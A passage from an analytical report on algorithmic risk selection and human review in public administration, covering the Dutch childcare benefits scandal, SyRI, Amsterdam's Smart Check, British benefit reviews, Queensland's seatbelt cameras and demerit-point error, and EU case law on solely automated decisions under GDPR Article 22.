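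Continuing a benefit during an appeal, as *Goldberg* in effect requires, protects people much better. TennCare members who appeal within 20 days of the notice can keep their coverage, but Davis never received the notice. Caudill put off care partly because TennCare had told her she might have to repay its cost if she lost. Delay weakens the protection further. Nearly half the hearings in Tennessee took place after the 90-day limit, and about 800 people whose appeals ran past it had no continued coverage. First-time applicants, including many of those refused in South Africa, have no payment to continue.

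An agency could also stop making cuts as soon as it learns of a fault. A general pause is expensive because people who no longer qualify stay on the programme. TennCare's membership grew from about 1.4 million to 1.7 million during the federal suspension, although some of the new members were no doubt eligible. A narrower pause would cost far less. In 2019 TennCare could have stopped terminating anyone with a history of SSI until it fixed the missing data. That would have protected Caudill but not Davis, because TennCare did not know which families it had mixed up.

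## How Dutch and British agencies choose whom to investigate

No agency can look closely at every benefit claim, so many use software to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. They generally describe this as a step before any decision, which an official makes after examining the evidence. In the Netherlands and Britain, families have suffered serious harm after software selected their files and before an official made that decision.

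### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the account later, so honest mistakes are common. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that the authority used to score applications by their risk of inaccuracy. According to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, the authority introduced the scores, which ran from 0 to 1, in 2013 to increase its checks at the least cost. Caseworkers examined the applications with the highest scores.

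The model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input. According to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty's researchers concluded that this gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores and amounted to racial profiling.

The authority also held data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted by January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that it still had this data on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The yes/no field would presumably have listed a parent with Dutch and Turkish passports as Dutch. But according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the authority also used dual nationality to classify risk automatically and to combat organised fraud. The Dutch privacy regulator found the data unnecessary for either purpose and fined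 the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021.

Caseworkers checked the flagged applications, but the authority did not tell them why the model had scored a file highly. Eychenne writes that even the caseworkers did not understand the criteria. Without that information, a caseworker can't tell whether to look for a wrong income figure or a missing contract, or whether the score mostly reflects the parent's nationality. She also has no basis for dismissing the flag as a mistake, so the safest course is to ask the parent for everything.

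### How a check became a ruinous debt

The model selected people for checks, but the repayment rules made those checks ruinous. Suppose a mother receives €12,000 in allowance for a year and has to pay €1,500 of the childcare bill herself, but can prove that she paid only €1,300. Until October 2019, the tax authority could demand the whole €12,000 back, because it read the law as giving her no entitlement unless she had paid her full share. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading for years. It then reversed its position, although the statute had not changed, so the harshness came partly from how officials and judges had read the law.

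Officials' own decisions did further damage. Eychenne reports that in 2014 they asked Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their allowance on childcare. The couple sent the details, and the office demanded more documents without specifying which ones. It then stopped the allowance and demanded repayment of €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents whom they had labelled, often on thin evidence, as deliberate or grossly negligent.

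Some families were investigated without being selected by the risk model. An anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected, and in 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used a single agency in Eindhoven. The authority also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, which led to a further fine of €3.7 million. The privacy regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority had often wrongly labelled people on that list as fraudsters, "with dire consequences", according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

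A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing the law and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned the following month. Of the roughly 70,000 parents who applied for compensation, the state has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

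The repayment rules were probably the larger cause of the financial harm to these parents, while the model and the officials' own suspicions helped determine which families suffered it. If the authority had removed nationality and picked files at random, the burden would have fallen more evenly, but a parent with a small shortfall would still have owed a full year's allowance. If it had recovered only the amount overpaid, far fewer families would have been ruined, although a discriminatory check would still have been unlawful and humiliating. There is no good public count of how many of these parents the model selected, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole scandal to an algorithm.

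### The ruling against SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system that let agencies combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including tax, benefit, housing and education records. Software compared the data with a risk model and produced reports on people who might be worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. Agencies used it only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

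In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that the system had reported them. The court held that the law's safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion.

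The government had argued that a risk report was only a signal for an investigator. The court agreed that a report had no legal consequences of its own, but found that it still significantly affected the subject's private life. The court did not decide whether a report was a solely automated decision under European data protection law. The government did not appeal.

The ruling concerned one secretive system and did not ban risk scoring. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

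### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the tax authority's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to assess new welfare applications and flag for investigation those that might contain errors. The city left out nationality, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, sought outside advice and tested the model for bias before using it on applicants.

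The training data were a problem from the start because they came from the city's own past investigations. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that if officials have checked one group more than others, their records will contain more violations by that group, even if its members break the rules no more often than anyone else. A model trained on those records will lead officials to check the same group again. Leaving out nationality does not solve this because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

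Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The city greatly reduced this gap in testing by giving some past cases more weight and others less. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, however, the model instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project after the pilot failed to produce the fewer, fairer investigations it had hoped for.

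One of the city's advisers had objected before the pilot. He told reporters, for an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, that using the algorithm on real people raised "unfixable problems". The pilot shows that a model can look fair on old cases and still treat new applicants unfairly. It does not prove the adviser right about every such model, because a larger or more representative set of past cases might have worked better. The city went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate, though their hunches may well be biased too.

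### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts its estimated overpayment rate at 9.7 per cent for 2024–25, so the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has good reason to look for errors. In 2022 it set up Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff recheck existing claims. Claimants get 14 days to send evidence, sometimes including years-old documents, and risk losing the benefit if they do not, according to Polish Express's *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*.

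Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records that a minister told Parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases. By November 2026 the department was running a trial of a machine learning model that helps choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said it would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

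The department says that decisions on selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". A few weeks earlier, a minister had said that the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. Neither makes a person responsible for choosing which claimants to review. Some of the reviewing agents work for an outside contractor, so a civil servant may be deciding on a file that someone else has assembled.

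The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. Its method, set out in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), adds the overpayments that staff find to the further overpayments it estimates would have followed if the errors had continued. Of the £1.168 billion it claimed up to March 2025, only £581 million related to the three years then complete. The rest was money it expected not to pay out later. This is a reasonable way to value an early correction, but the total depends heavily on how long the department assumes errors would have lasted.

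Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab point out that only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors, which matches the department's own figures. By March 2025 the department had completed 1,149,940 reviews. It found errors, including underpayments, in 243,600 of them and nothing wrong in more than 900,000. The share with errors fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in the third as the programme grew.

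These figures predate the machine learning trial, so they do not measure the new model. Whether 21 per cent reflects good targeting depends on how common errors are among all claims. If 10 per cent of claims contain an error, 200 random reviews would find about 20 of them. A method with a 21 per cent rate would find 42, about twice as many, but would still put 158 people with correct claims through a review. To judge the new model, the department would have to review a random group of claims as well as the selected group and publish both error rates.

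It has made a similar comparison for an older model, which scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, that model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. But the direct savings were small. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

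Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the older model selected. The department saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment, partly because a human always makes the decision. Human review may prevent wrongful refusals, but it can't correct the selection. If the model flags disabled claimants with correct claims twice as often as others, they will go through twice as many checks even if caseworkers clear them all.

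### When the flag stopped the money

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit payments to about 23,500 families before hearing from the parents. Child benefit normally ends when a family has been abroad for more than eight weeks. HMRC had compared its records with Home Office travel data and flagged families who appeared to have left the country without returning.

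The data often missed the return journey. Some parents had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, and others had booked a trip but never travelled. HMRC had also dropped a check against payroll records, which would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. It stopped the payments before asking parents to prove that they lived there. By the end of 2025 it had confirmed that nearly 15,000 of the families, more than 60 per cent, were still entitled to the benefit.

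HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and said it would give parents a month to respond before suspending payments. A simple comparison of two databases had produced the errors without any machine learning, because HMRC treated a missing record of a return flight as sufficient reason to stop paying.

DWP had also let flags interrupt payments. Stevens's *Risky business* describes claimants who went without Universal Credit for months after the department flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP had heard from 29 such constituents. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department later stopped routinely suspending flagged claims after feedback from claimants and politicians. The department's new bank checks, which began in October 2026, have a stronger safeguard. Banks report accounts that may break a benefit rule, but Flanagan's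 *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* explains that the department cannot decide anyone's entitlement on that information alone.

### Whether selection is itself a decision

Classing selection as preparation rather than as a decision has legal consequences. De Bellis explains in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* that Dutch law requires an authority to fully and promptly disclose the assumptions and data behind an automated decision. In Britain, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, benefit claimants are entitled to a written explanation of decisions that carry a right of appeal. An agency that classes selection as preparation can avoid such duties until it changes somebody's payment, which never happens to most of the people it selects.

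Agencies have a reasonable case for treating selection as preparation for a decision. A review changes nobody's entitlement, and inspectors have always chosen whom to check without giving reasons, often on a tip-off or a hunch. Someone picked at random bears the same burden, and the agency could give her no other reason for picking her. If every claimant could appeal against being selected, the appeals might take more effort than the reviews. DWP also argues in its *Universal Credit Advances Model* that the alternative to risk scoring is to demand full evidence from everyone, which would slow payments to all legitimate claimants.

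But reviews can be a considerable burden on honest claimants. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab says most people reviewed will turn out to have received the right amount, but only after weeks of stress and the threat of losing their income. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* and raised significant questions about whether the process can be kept fair. This sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are, but with over 900,000 reviews a year, there will be many even if they are rare.

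A biased model also affects far more people than one inspector's hunch, as Colorado's miscoded rules did, and many of them never learn that they have been scored. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a European city that scored welfare recipients on their mental health history, relationships and languages. Few of those under investigation knew about the scoring.

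The agencies argue for secrecy on the grounds that fraudsters would adapt. This argument is persuasive for exact thresholds and combinations of factors. If DWP announced that it reviews self-employed claimants who report less than £400 a month, some would report just over £400. The argument is much weaker for broad criteria. DWP will not publish the full list of indicators for its bank checks, but it has disclosed two: savings above £16,000 for Universal Credit claimants, and more than four weeks abroad for people on Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. Both are close to the ordinary eligibility rules, which anyone planning a fraud could look up.

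Reasons for keeping a model secret from the public also don't justify keeping it from auditors. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that a committee of MPs asked DWP to share its fairness results "in confidence if necessary". An independent body could examine the full model in confidence, and the department could publish error rates and the number of people wrongly selected in each group.

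On balance, claimants selected for a review should not have a full right of appeal as long as their payments continue. The agency should instead have to tell them which part of the claim is in question, ask only for evidence about that part and allow enough time to find it. The Administrative Fairness Lab has proposed similar changes, along with a limit of one review per person a year. If an agency suspends a payment because of a flag, as HMRC did, it has in practice made a decision against the family and should have to give reasons before doing so.

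The caseworker also needs an explanation. If she knows that a flag came from a mismatch between two addresses, she can resolve it with one question. If she has only a high score, as in the Dutch childcare cases, she has the formal power to clear the family but cannot tell when she has checked enough to do so.

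## Traffic cameras and driving licences in Queensland

Queensland's roadside cameras, like the Dutch and British systems, use software to select people for human review. But Queensland's reviewers have much better evidence than caseworkers in those countries, because every flag comes with a photograph. If they agree that it shows an offence, the driver gets a fine and demerit points, and a driver with enough points can lose her licence. In 2023 the state discovered that its system had been giving some drivers twice as many points as the law allowed, and that hundreds had wrongly lost their licences.

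### From photograph to fine

iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the state's transport department first deployed the cameras, developed by the company Acusensus, in July 2021. They photograph people in the front seats of passing vehicles, and image-recognition software looks for drivers using phones and for people without a properly fastened seatbelt.

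The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how people then review the photographs that the software has flagged. The photographs are first cropped automatically to protect people's identities. An employee of the vendor, the outside company that runs the system, checks each one, dismisses those that show no offence, and sends the rest to the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury. Two people there review each apparent offence and decide whether to issue a fine, which the vendor cannot do.

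The audit gives the volumes for 2024, when the system used nine portable devices and 12 fixed lanes.

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of software assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Software assessments | 208.4 million | 100% |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 0.07% |
| Fines | 114,000 | 0.05% |

People checked about one in 77 of the software's assessments, and about one in 1,800 led to a fine. The software can assess the same photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so the shares of photographs may be different. If it assessed every photograph twice, people could have seen up to 2.6 per cent of the photographs.

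The reviewers did more than confirm the software's results. The vendor's staff dropped about 95 per cent of the cases they reviewed, and the Revenue Office issued no fine in about 17 per cent of the cases that reached it. Fining everyone the software flagged would have produced about 24 times as many fines as the state issued. That ratio partly reflects a deliberate choice, since the Audit Office explains that the large number of vendor reviews allows more checking while the software improves. The ratio also does not show how many of the 114,000 fines were right. That total includes fines the state later withdrew, which the audit does not count separately.

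### What the auditors found

The auditors were fairly positive about the routine controls. The department checks each week that the software's results agree with human assessments, and reviews the vendor's performance each quarter with the Revenue Office present. An oversight board meets regularly and records its decisions.

They were more critical of how the department had thought about the system's wider risks. Since September 2024, state policy has required agencies to assess the ethical risks of every AI system they use, including risks to fairness and accountability. A year later the department had not fully assessed the cameras and was relying mainly on earlier privacy assessments. It also had no central list of its AI systems. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2025) pointed out in its reply that it had introduced the cameras before the policy existed, but it agreed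 to the recommendations.

The safeguards listed in the audit range from the vendor's contract to the driver's right to contest the fine in court. None of them covers the demerit points that follow a fine, although the department had found a serious fault in its handling of those points two years earlier.

### Points that the law did not allow

Queensland doubles the demerit points for certain offences if a driver commits a second one within a year. The Queensland Government's *Double demerit points* lists driving without a seatbelt and failing to make sure that passengers under 16 wear one. A driver is also responsible for an adult passenger's seatbelt, but that offence carries only the ordinary points.

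Suppose Leah has a full licence, which is at risk once she has 12 points. At the rates that applied in mid-2026, she gets four points in March for driving without a seatbelt. In September a camera photographs her 30-year-old brother in the passenger seat without a seatbelt while she is driving. She should get four more points, for a total of eight, but the faulty system would have given her eight more, for a total of 12.

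Before 1 November 2021, only police officers at the roadside enforced the seatbelt rules, and they could establish a passenger's age. The state then moved enforcement to cameras, which could not. The law required this information, but the system doubled the points without it.

The fault lasted until 31 August 2023, when the department found it while analysing offences from the system. Mark Bailey's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), a statement by the then transport minister, put the number of people affected at 1,842, based on a first look at the data. Of these, 121 were serving a suspension and 505 had already served one. A further 868 were serving or had completed a "good driving behaviour period", a year in which a driver keeps the licence on stricter terms. Nearly 300 of the 1,842 had never held a licence.

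Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* has a misleading headline. Bailey said the state had recorded all the offences correctly and charged the right fines, so the image recognition was not to blame for the mistake, which was in the demerit points.

Bailey apologised and promised to reverse the extra points, but he told people with suspended licences not to drive until the department had dealt with their cases. Drivers whom the state knew it had probably wronged therefore still had to stay off the road. Four days later, in *Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), he told parliament that the department had contacted or tried to contact all 121 drivers with current suspensions. It was still working out how to correct their records. He had legal advice on reissuing licences quickly, and the department had appointed the firm Pinnacle QM to lead an independent review.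 Neither statement offered compensation to the 505 people who had already served a suspension, for whom a corrected record came too late to help much.

### What the reviewers could not see

Under the procedure the auditors describe, three people would have looked at the photograph of Leah's brother and correctly concluded that he was not wearing a seatbelt. The error arose later, when software applied a rule about repeat offences to Leah's driving record and nobody checked the result, so a fourth reviewer of the photograph would not have helped.

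In a privacy assessment, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2024) assures readers that "decisions about offences are not automated". This is accurate but covers only offences, and losing a licence usually matters more to a driver than the finding that she committed an offence. The jobseeker cancellations divided the work in the same way, with an official judging the excuse and software stopping the payment.

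A photograph may not show whether the driver committed an offence either. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026), some courts have held that a driver is not guilty if she took some steps to make sure her passenger was wearing a seatbelt. They reasoned that she should be watching the road, not her passenger. If Leah told her brother to buckle up and he undid the belt ten minutes later, she may have a good defence that a reviewer could not see in the photograph.

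This could affect many people, as the state issued more than 78,000 camera fines for seatbelts between January 2024 and February 2026, including over 52,000 for passengers. The department maintains that these penalties are valid but has warned that further successful challenges could damage the integrity of camera enforcement. Most drivers will presumably pay without learning that the defence exists. It would help to include a question on the fine notice about what the driver did to get the passenger to wear a seatbelt, provided someone at the Revenue Office read the answers.

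### A Dutch fine that passed human review

People also misread photographs. In November 2023 a Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, received a €380 fine for using his phone at the wheel a month earlier. He looked up the photograph and concluded that he had been scratching his head. Reports in the AI Incident Database describe his hand as empty, although at first glance he seems to be on the phone. A person had checked the photograph and approved the fine before it went out. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* describes Hansen as an AI specialist. He contested the fine.

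According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the police system MONOcam finds a number plate, locates the matching windscreen and searches the driver's side for hands, mobile devices and phone holders. A hand against the side of the head is an obvious source of false alarms, which the human check exists to catch. The reviewer may have trusted the flag too readily, which would be automation bias, or may have independently judged that the picture showed a phone. One case cannot show which is more common, or how often such mistakes happen. A second Dutch driver reported a similar fine in July 2025, after holding an ice pack to her face on the way home from the dentist, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025).

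Queensland's use of two reviewers at the Revenue Office should reduce this risk. If each independently missed one false alarm in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. The real benefit is probably smaller, because they look at the same picture and if one misjudges a hand, the other often will too.

Hansen had an advantage over the Queensland drivers because he knew what he had been doing that day and could compare it with the photograph. To notice that the points were wrong, Leah would have had to know that doubling depends on a passenger's age. The fault lasted 22 months, which suggests that drivers' complaints are a poor way to find such errors.

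### Every fine, or only before a licence is lost

The argument for concentrating human effort on licence suspensions is that a suspended driver may lose their job, which is more serious than paying a fine. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions similarly requires more human involvement in decisions with more serious effects. Far fewer people lose a licence than get a fine, so officials could spend longer on each suspension.

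But a fine of A$1,295, the rate for 2026–27, is a serious penalty for someone on a low wage. For some drivers, the two stages are barely separate. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Departmental Brief on the Transport and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) gives the limit for learner and provisional drivers as four points, so at the mid-2026 rate a single seatbelt fine could put their licences at risk. An official who reviews a suspension months later has to rely on the earlier findings. If one of them came from a misread photograph, she would have to reopen that finding to discover the mistake.

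Checking every fine also costs little compared with the value of the fines. If each of the two Revenue Office reviewers spent a minute on each of the 137,000 cases, the work would take about 4,600 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. At the 2026–27 rate, 114,000 fines are worth about A$148 million. Because so many of the software's flags turn out to be wrong, there is no good case for dropping this check. Nobody can judge a car's speed from a photograph, so for speed cameras, regular calibration protects drivers better than an extra human check.

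A human check before suspension would help only if the official could see how the points total had been calculated. Someone who saw only "12 points" on the screen and confirmed that the limit was 12 would have approved all 626 wrongful suspensions. To catch the errors, an official would need a list showing each offence, its date, its points and the reason for any doubling, as well as the power to stop the suspension.

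The department records demerit points only once a fine is final, for example because the driver has paid it or been convicted in court. Its notices of licence sanctions give at least 21 days' warning, so an official could look at the record in that time without delaying the sanction.

Even so, checking each driver's record would be an inefficient way to find a fault in the rule itself. Before launch, the department could have run three invented cases through the system: a repeat offence with a passenger aged 10, another with a passenger aged 30, and another with a passenger of unknown age. The third would have shown that the rule depended on the passenger's age, which the cameras could not supply. After launch, the error affected only about 84 people a month on average, so a lawyer could have compared the first few doubled penalties for passengers with the regulation and found the same problem.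 The analysis that exposed the fault, nearly two years late, was presumably a check of this sort.

People are harder to replace where the law requires judgement. Drivers who lose their licences for speeding by more than 40 kilometres an hour can ask a magistrate for permission to keep driving if the suspension would cause severe hardship. The 2026 bill moves these applications to officials in the department, who must weigh the driver's traffic history against the effect on her and her family. A driver who is refused a permit can ask for an internal review and then appeal to a magistrate. But officials consider hardship only if the driver applies, and a permit would not correct an error in her demerit points.

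A human check before suspension would also miss drivers who keep their records clean by fraud. According to UA.News' *Queensland woman charged over 1,266 alleged traffic offence transfers*, police charged a woman who had allegedly let other drivers put 1,266 offences and 1,150 demerit points in her name. Those drivers would never have reached the limit, so no official would have reviewed their records. Software that counted how often one person accepted blame for others' offences could have flagged her much earlier, and an investigator could then have examined the declarations.

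The bill removes the points for passengers' seatbelt offences but keeps the fine. It also lets a driver name a passenger aged 16 or over, who then becomes liable instead, although the *Transport and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* as introduced left the start date for this change to a later proclamation. With no points to double, Leah's licence would no longer depend on whether her brother wears his seatbelt. Removing the points is a better remedy than adding a reviewer, because the cameras never captured enough information to apply that penalty correctly.

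## European and British law on solely automated decisions

Queensland says it does not automate decisions about offences. In the European Union, an agency's legal duties depend heavily on whether such a statement is true. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes about people on its own. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU but replaced it with a more permissive one in February 2026.

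### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that this is a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even if nobody complains.

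The GDPR does not define a decision, and the Court reads the word broadly enough to include a calculation that affects someone. The web page that turned away Conticelli's restaurant owner would probably count as a decision. Refusing a benefit or suspending a licence has legal effects. The GDPR gives software refusing an online credit application as an example of a serious effect.

The word "solely" causes the most trouble, because an agency may be tempted to escape the prohibition by putting a person somewhere in the process. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines in 2018. They asked for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result, since a process is no less automated when an official clicks "approve" on every case.

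Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if that person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies usually need such a law, because they seldom make contracts with claimants, and someone who needs help with rent can hardly refuse consent. If the decision uses health records or other sensitive data, the agency needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

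The GDPR lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision as safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or consent. Read literally, this would let a parliament authorise software to refuse benefits without giving claimants a right to human intervention. The Court closed this gap in SCHUFA by holding that an authorising law must include the same rights and require suitable statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

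Article 22 therefore does not guarantee that a human makes the first decision. Suppose an EU country passed a law that let software decide rent supplement claims like Ana's. The software could refuse her claim, and an official would have to look at it only if she objected. Her right to human intervention would then amount to a right to internal review. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police forces and prosecutors.

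### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

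On that view, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had not made a decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

This shifted attention from the person who signs the refusal to whatever determines it. Software alone had produced OQ's score, so a bank employee's later involvement did not take the score outside Article 22. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the Court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about its influence on banks. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the Court might well have ruled the other way.

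Suppose a benefits agency gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. If a score above 80 suspends payments until someone opens the file, Article 22 applies, because the claimant loses money before any human is involved. If payments continue and a caseworker judges the evidence without relying on the score, the agency has a good argument that the caseworker makes the decision.

Decisions are harder to classify when a caseworker sees the score and refuses 97 of every 100 claims above 80. This resembles SCHUFA, but the percentage alone does not show that she relied on the score, because she may have found forged payslips in all 97 files. The agency would need to find out what she would have decided without the score.

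The Australian aged care tool would be an easier case. Its result binds the delegates, so under SCHUFA that result would almost certainly count as the decision, even if a delegate signs it.

The Court relied partly on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the risks of profiling. Those reasons apply just as well inside a single agency. The Court was also worried about a gap between two companies, but a public body that calculates its own scores could fairly reply that it leaves no such gap, because it can explain them.

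### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to a public agency. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) concerned AMAS, a system that the public employment service had developed to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sorted them into groups with high, medium or low prospects, using data including their age, sex, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties and work history. The data excluded motivation, debt and housing problems. An adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker and then choose the final group.

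The groups affected what help people could get. Jobseekers with low prospects could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless the service found a proper legal basis for it. The authority warned that advisers with little time for each appointment might simply adopt the score. A lower court lifted the ban because the service's internal guidelines gave advisers the last word. The court treated any habit of following the score as a separate question of whether staff obeyed the guidelines.

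The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling. It held that an adviser's formal power to make the final choice did not rule out an automated decision. If the score largely determined a jobseeker's group and so affected her significantly, the score itself counted as an automated decision. The court also held that the employment service's existing statute allowed it to use the data to assess people's prospects, but that permission to make automated decisions was a separate question. This distinction matters for other agencies, which may have a general power to process data but no law that authorises software to decide.

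The lower court reconsidered the case and ruled for the employment service again in September 2025. This time it examined the advisers' role in more detail and concluded that their part was "not merely formal". Advisers interviewed every jobseeker before the assessment, could see an explanation of the score and could ask a colleague to check it. They had to depart from the score when they disagreed with it, and the software could not undo their changes. The service also tracked those changes so that it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the results.

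On paper, this gave advisers far more control than Dutch childcare caseworkers or Australian aged care assessors had, but instructions and training show only what advisers were supposed to do. A count of how often advisers changed the group during the pilot, which had begun in late 2018, would be stronger evidence of what they did. The authority had cited expert reports on automation bias, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would be prone to it.

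The ruling was of little use to the employment service. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already deleted all the AMAS data and that the project is over.

### Dutch risk selection after SCHUFA

The SCHUFA ruling also worried Dutch agencies that use software to choose whom to investigate. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) describe two differing official views in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. In 2024 the government's lawyers advised that such selection could well amount to automated decision-making. That October the Dutch data protection authority took a narrower view, saying that selecting someone is not necessarily a decision and that agencies need no specific legislation if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.

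The authority's position is sensible for a check that a claimant barely notices. But selection for a long review that threatens her income may itself affect her significantly. The SyRI court, applying human rights law, found that even a risk report had a significant effect. The authority asks agencies to make sure that selection has no other significant effects, but this protection depends largely on how honestly agencies look for them.

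Drouen and colleagues asked 86 public bodies how they use these tools and held group discussions with eleven. The discussions suggested that the prohibition did not apply to the tools described. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the researchers did not examine the tools in use, and some organisations were still working out which ones they had. Many organisations said that a risk score did not influence how staff later handled the file. Nobody seems to have tested whether this was true, although it is the decisive fact under SCHUFA. The researchers also found that the organisations had generally not considered discrimination explicitly when developing and managing the tools.

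### What an explanation must contain

Anyone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment firm cited trade secrecy and told her little. Despite the refusal, the information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

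An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores calculated over about a year, so that she could check the firm's account. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this standard, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

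Telling people what would have changed a decision could work well for public benefits. Suppose a model flags Karim's claim and his housing benefit stops. The agency explains that the model used his income, household size and address history, and that it would not have flagged him if the population register had shown one fewer adult at his address. Unlike a page of statistical weights, this explanation helps Karim, who realises that a former flatmate never deregistered and can prove it.

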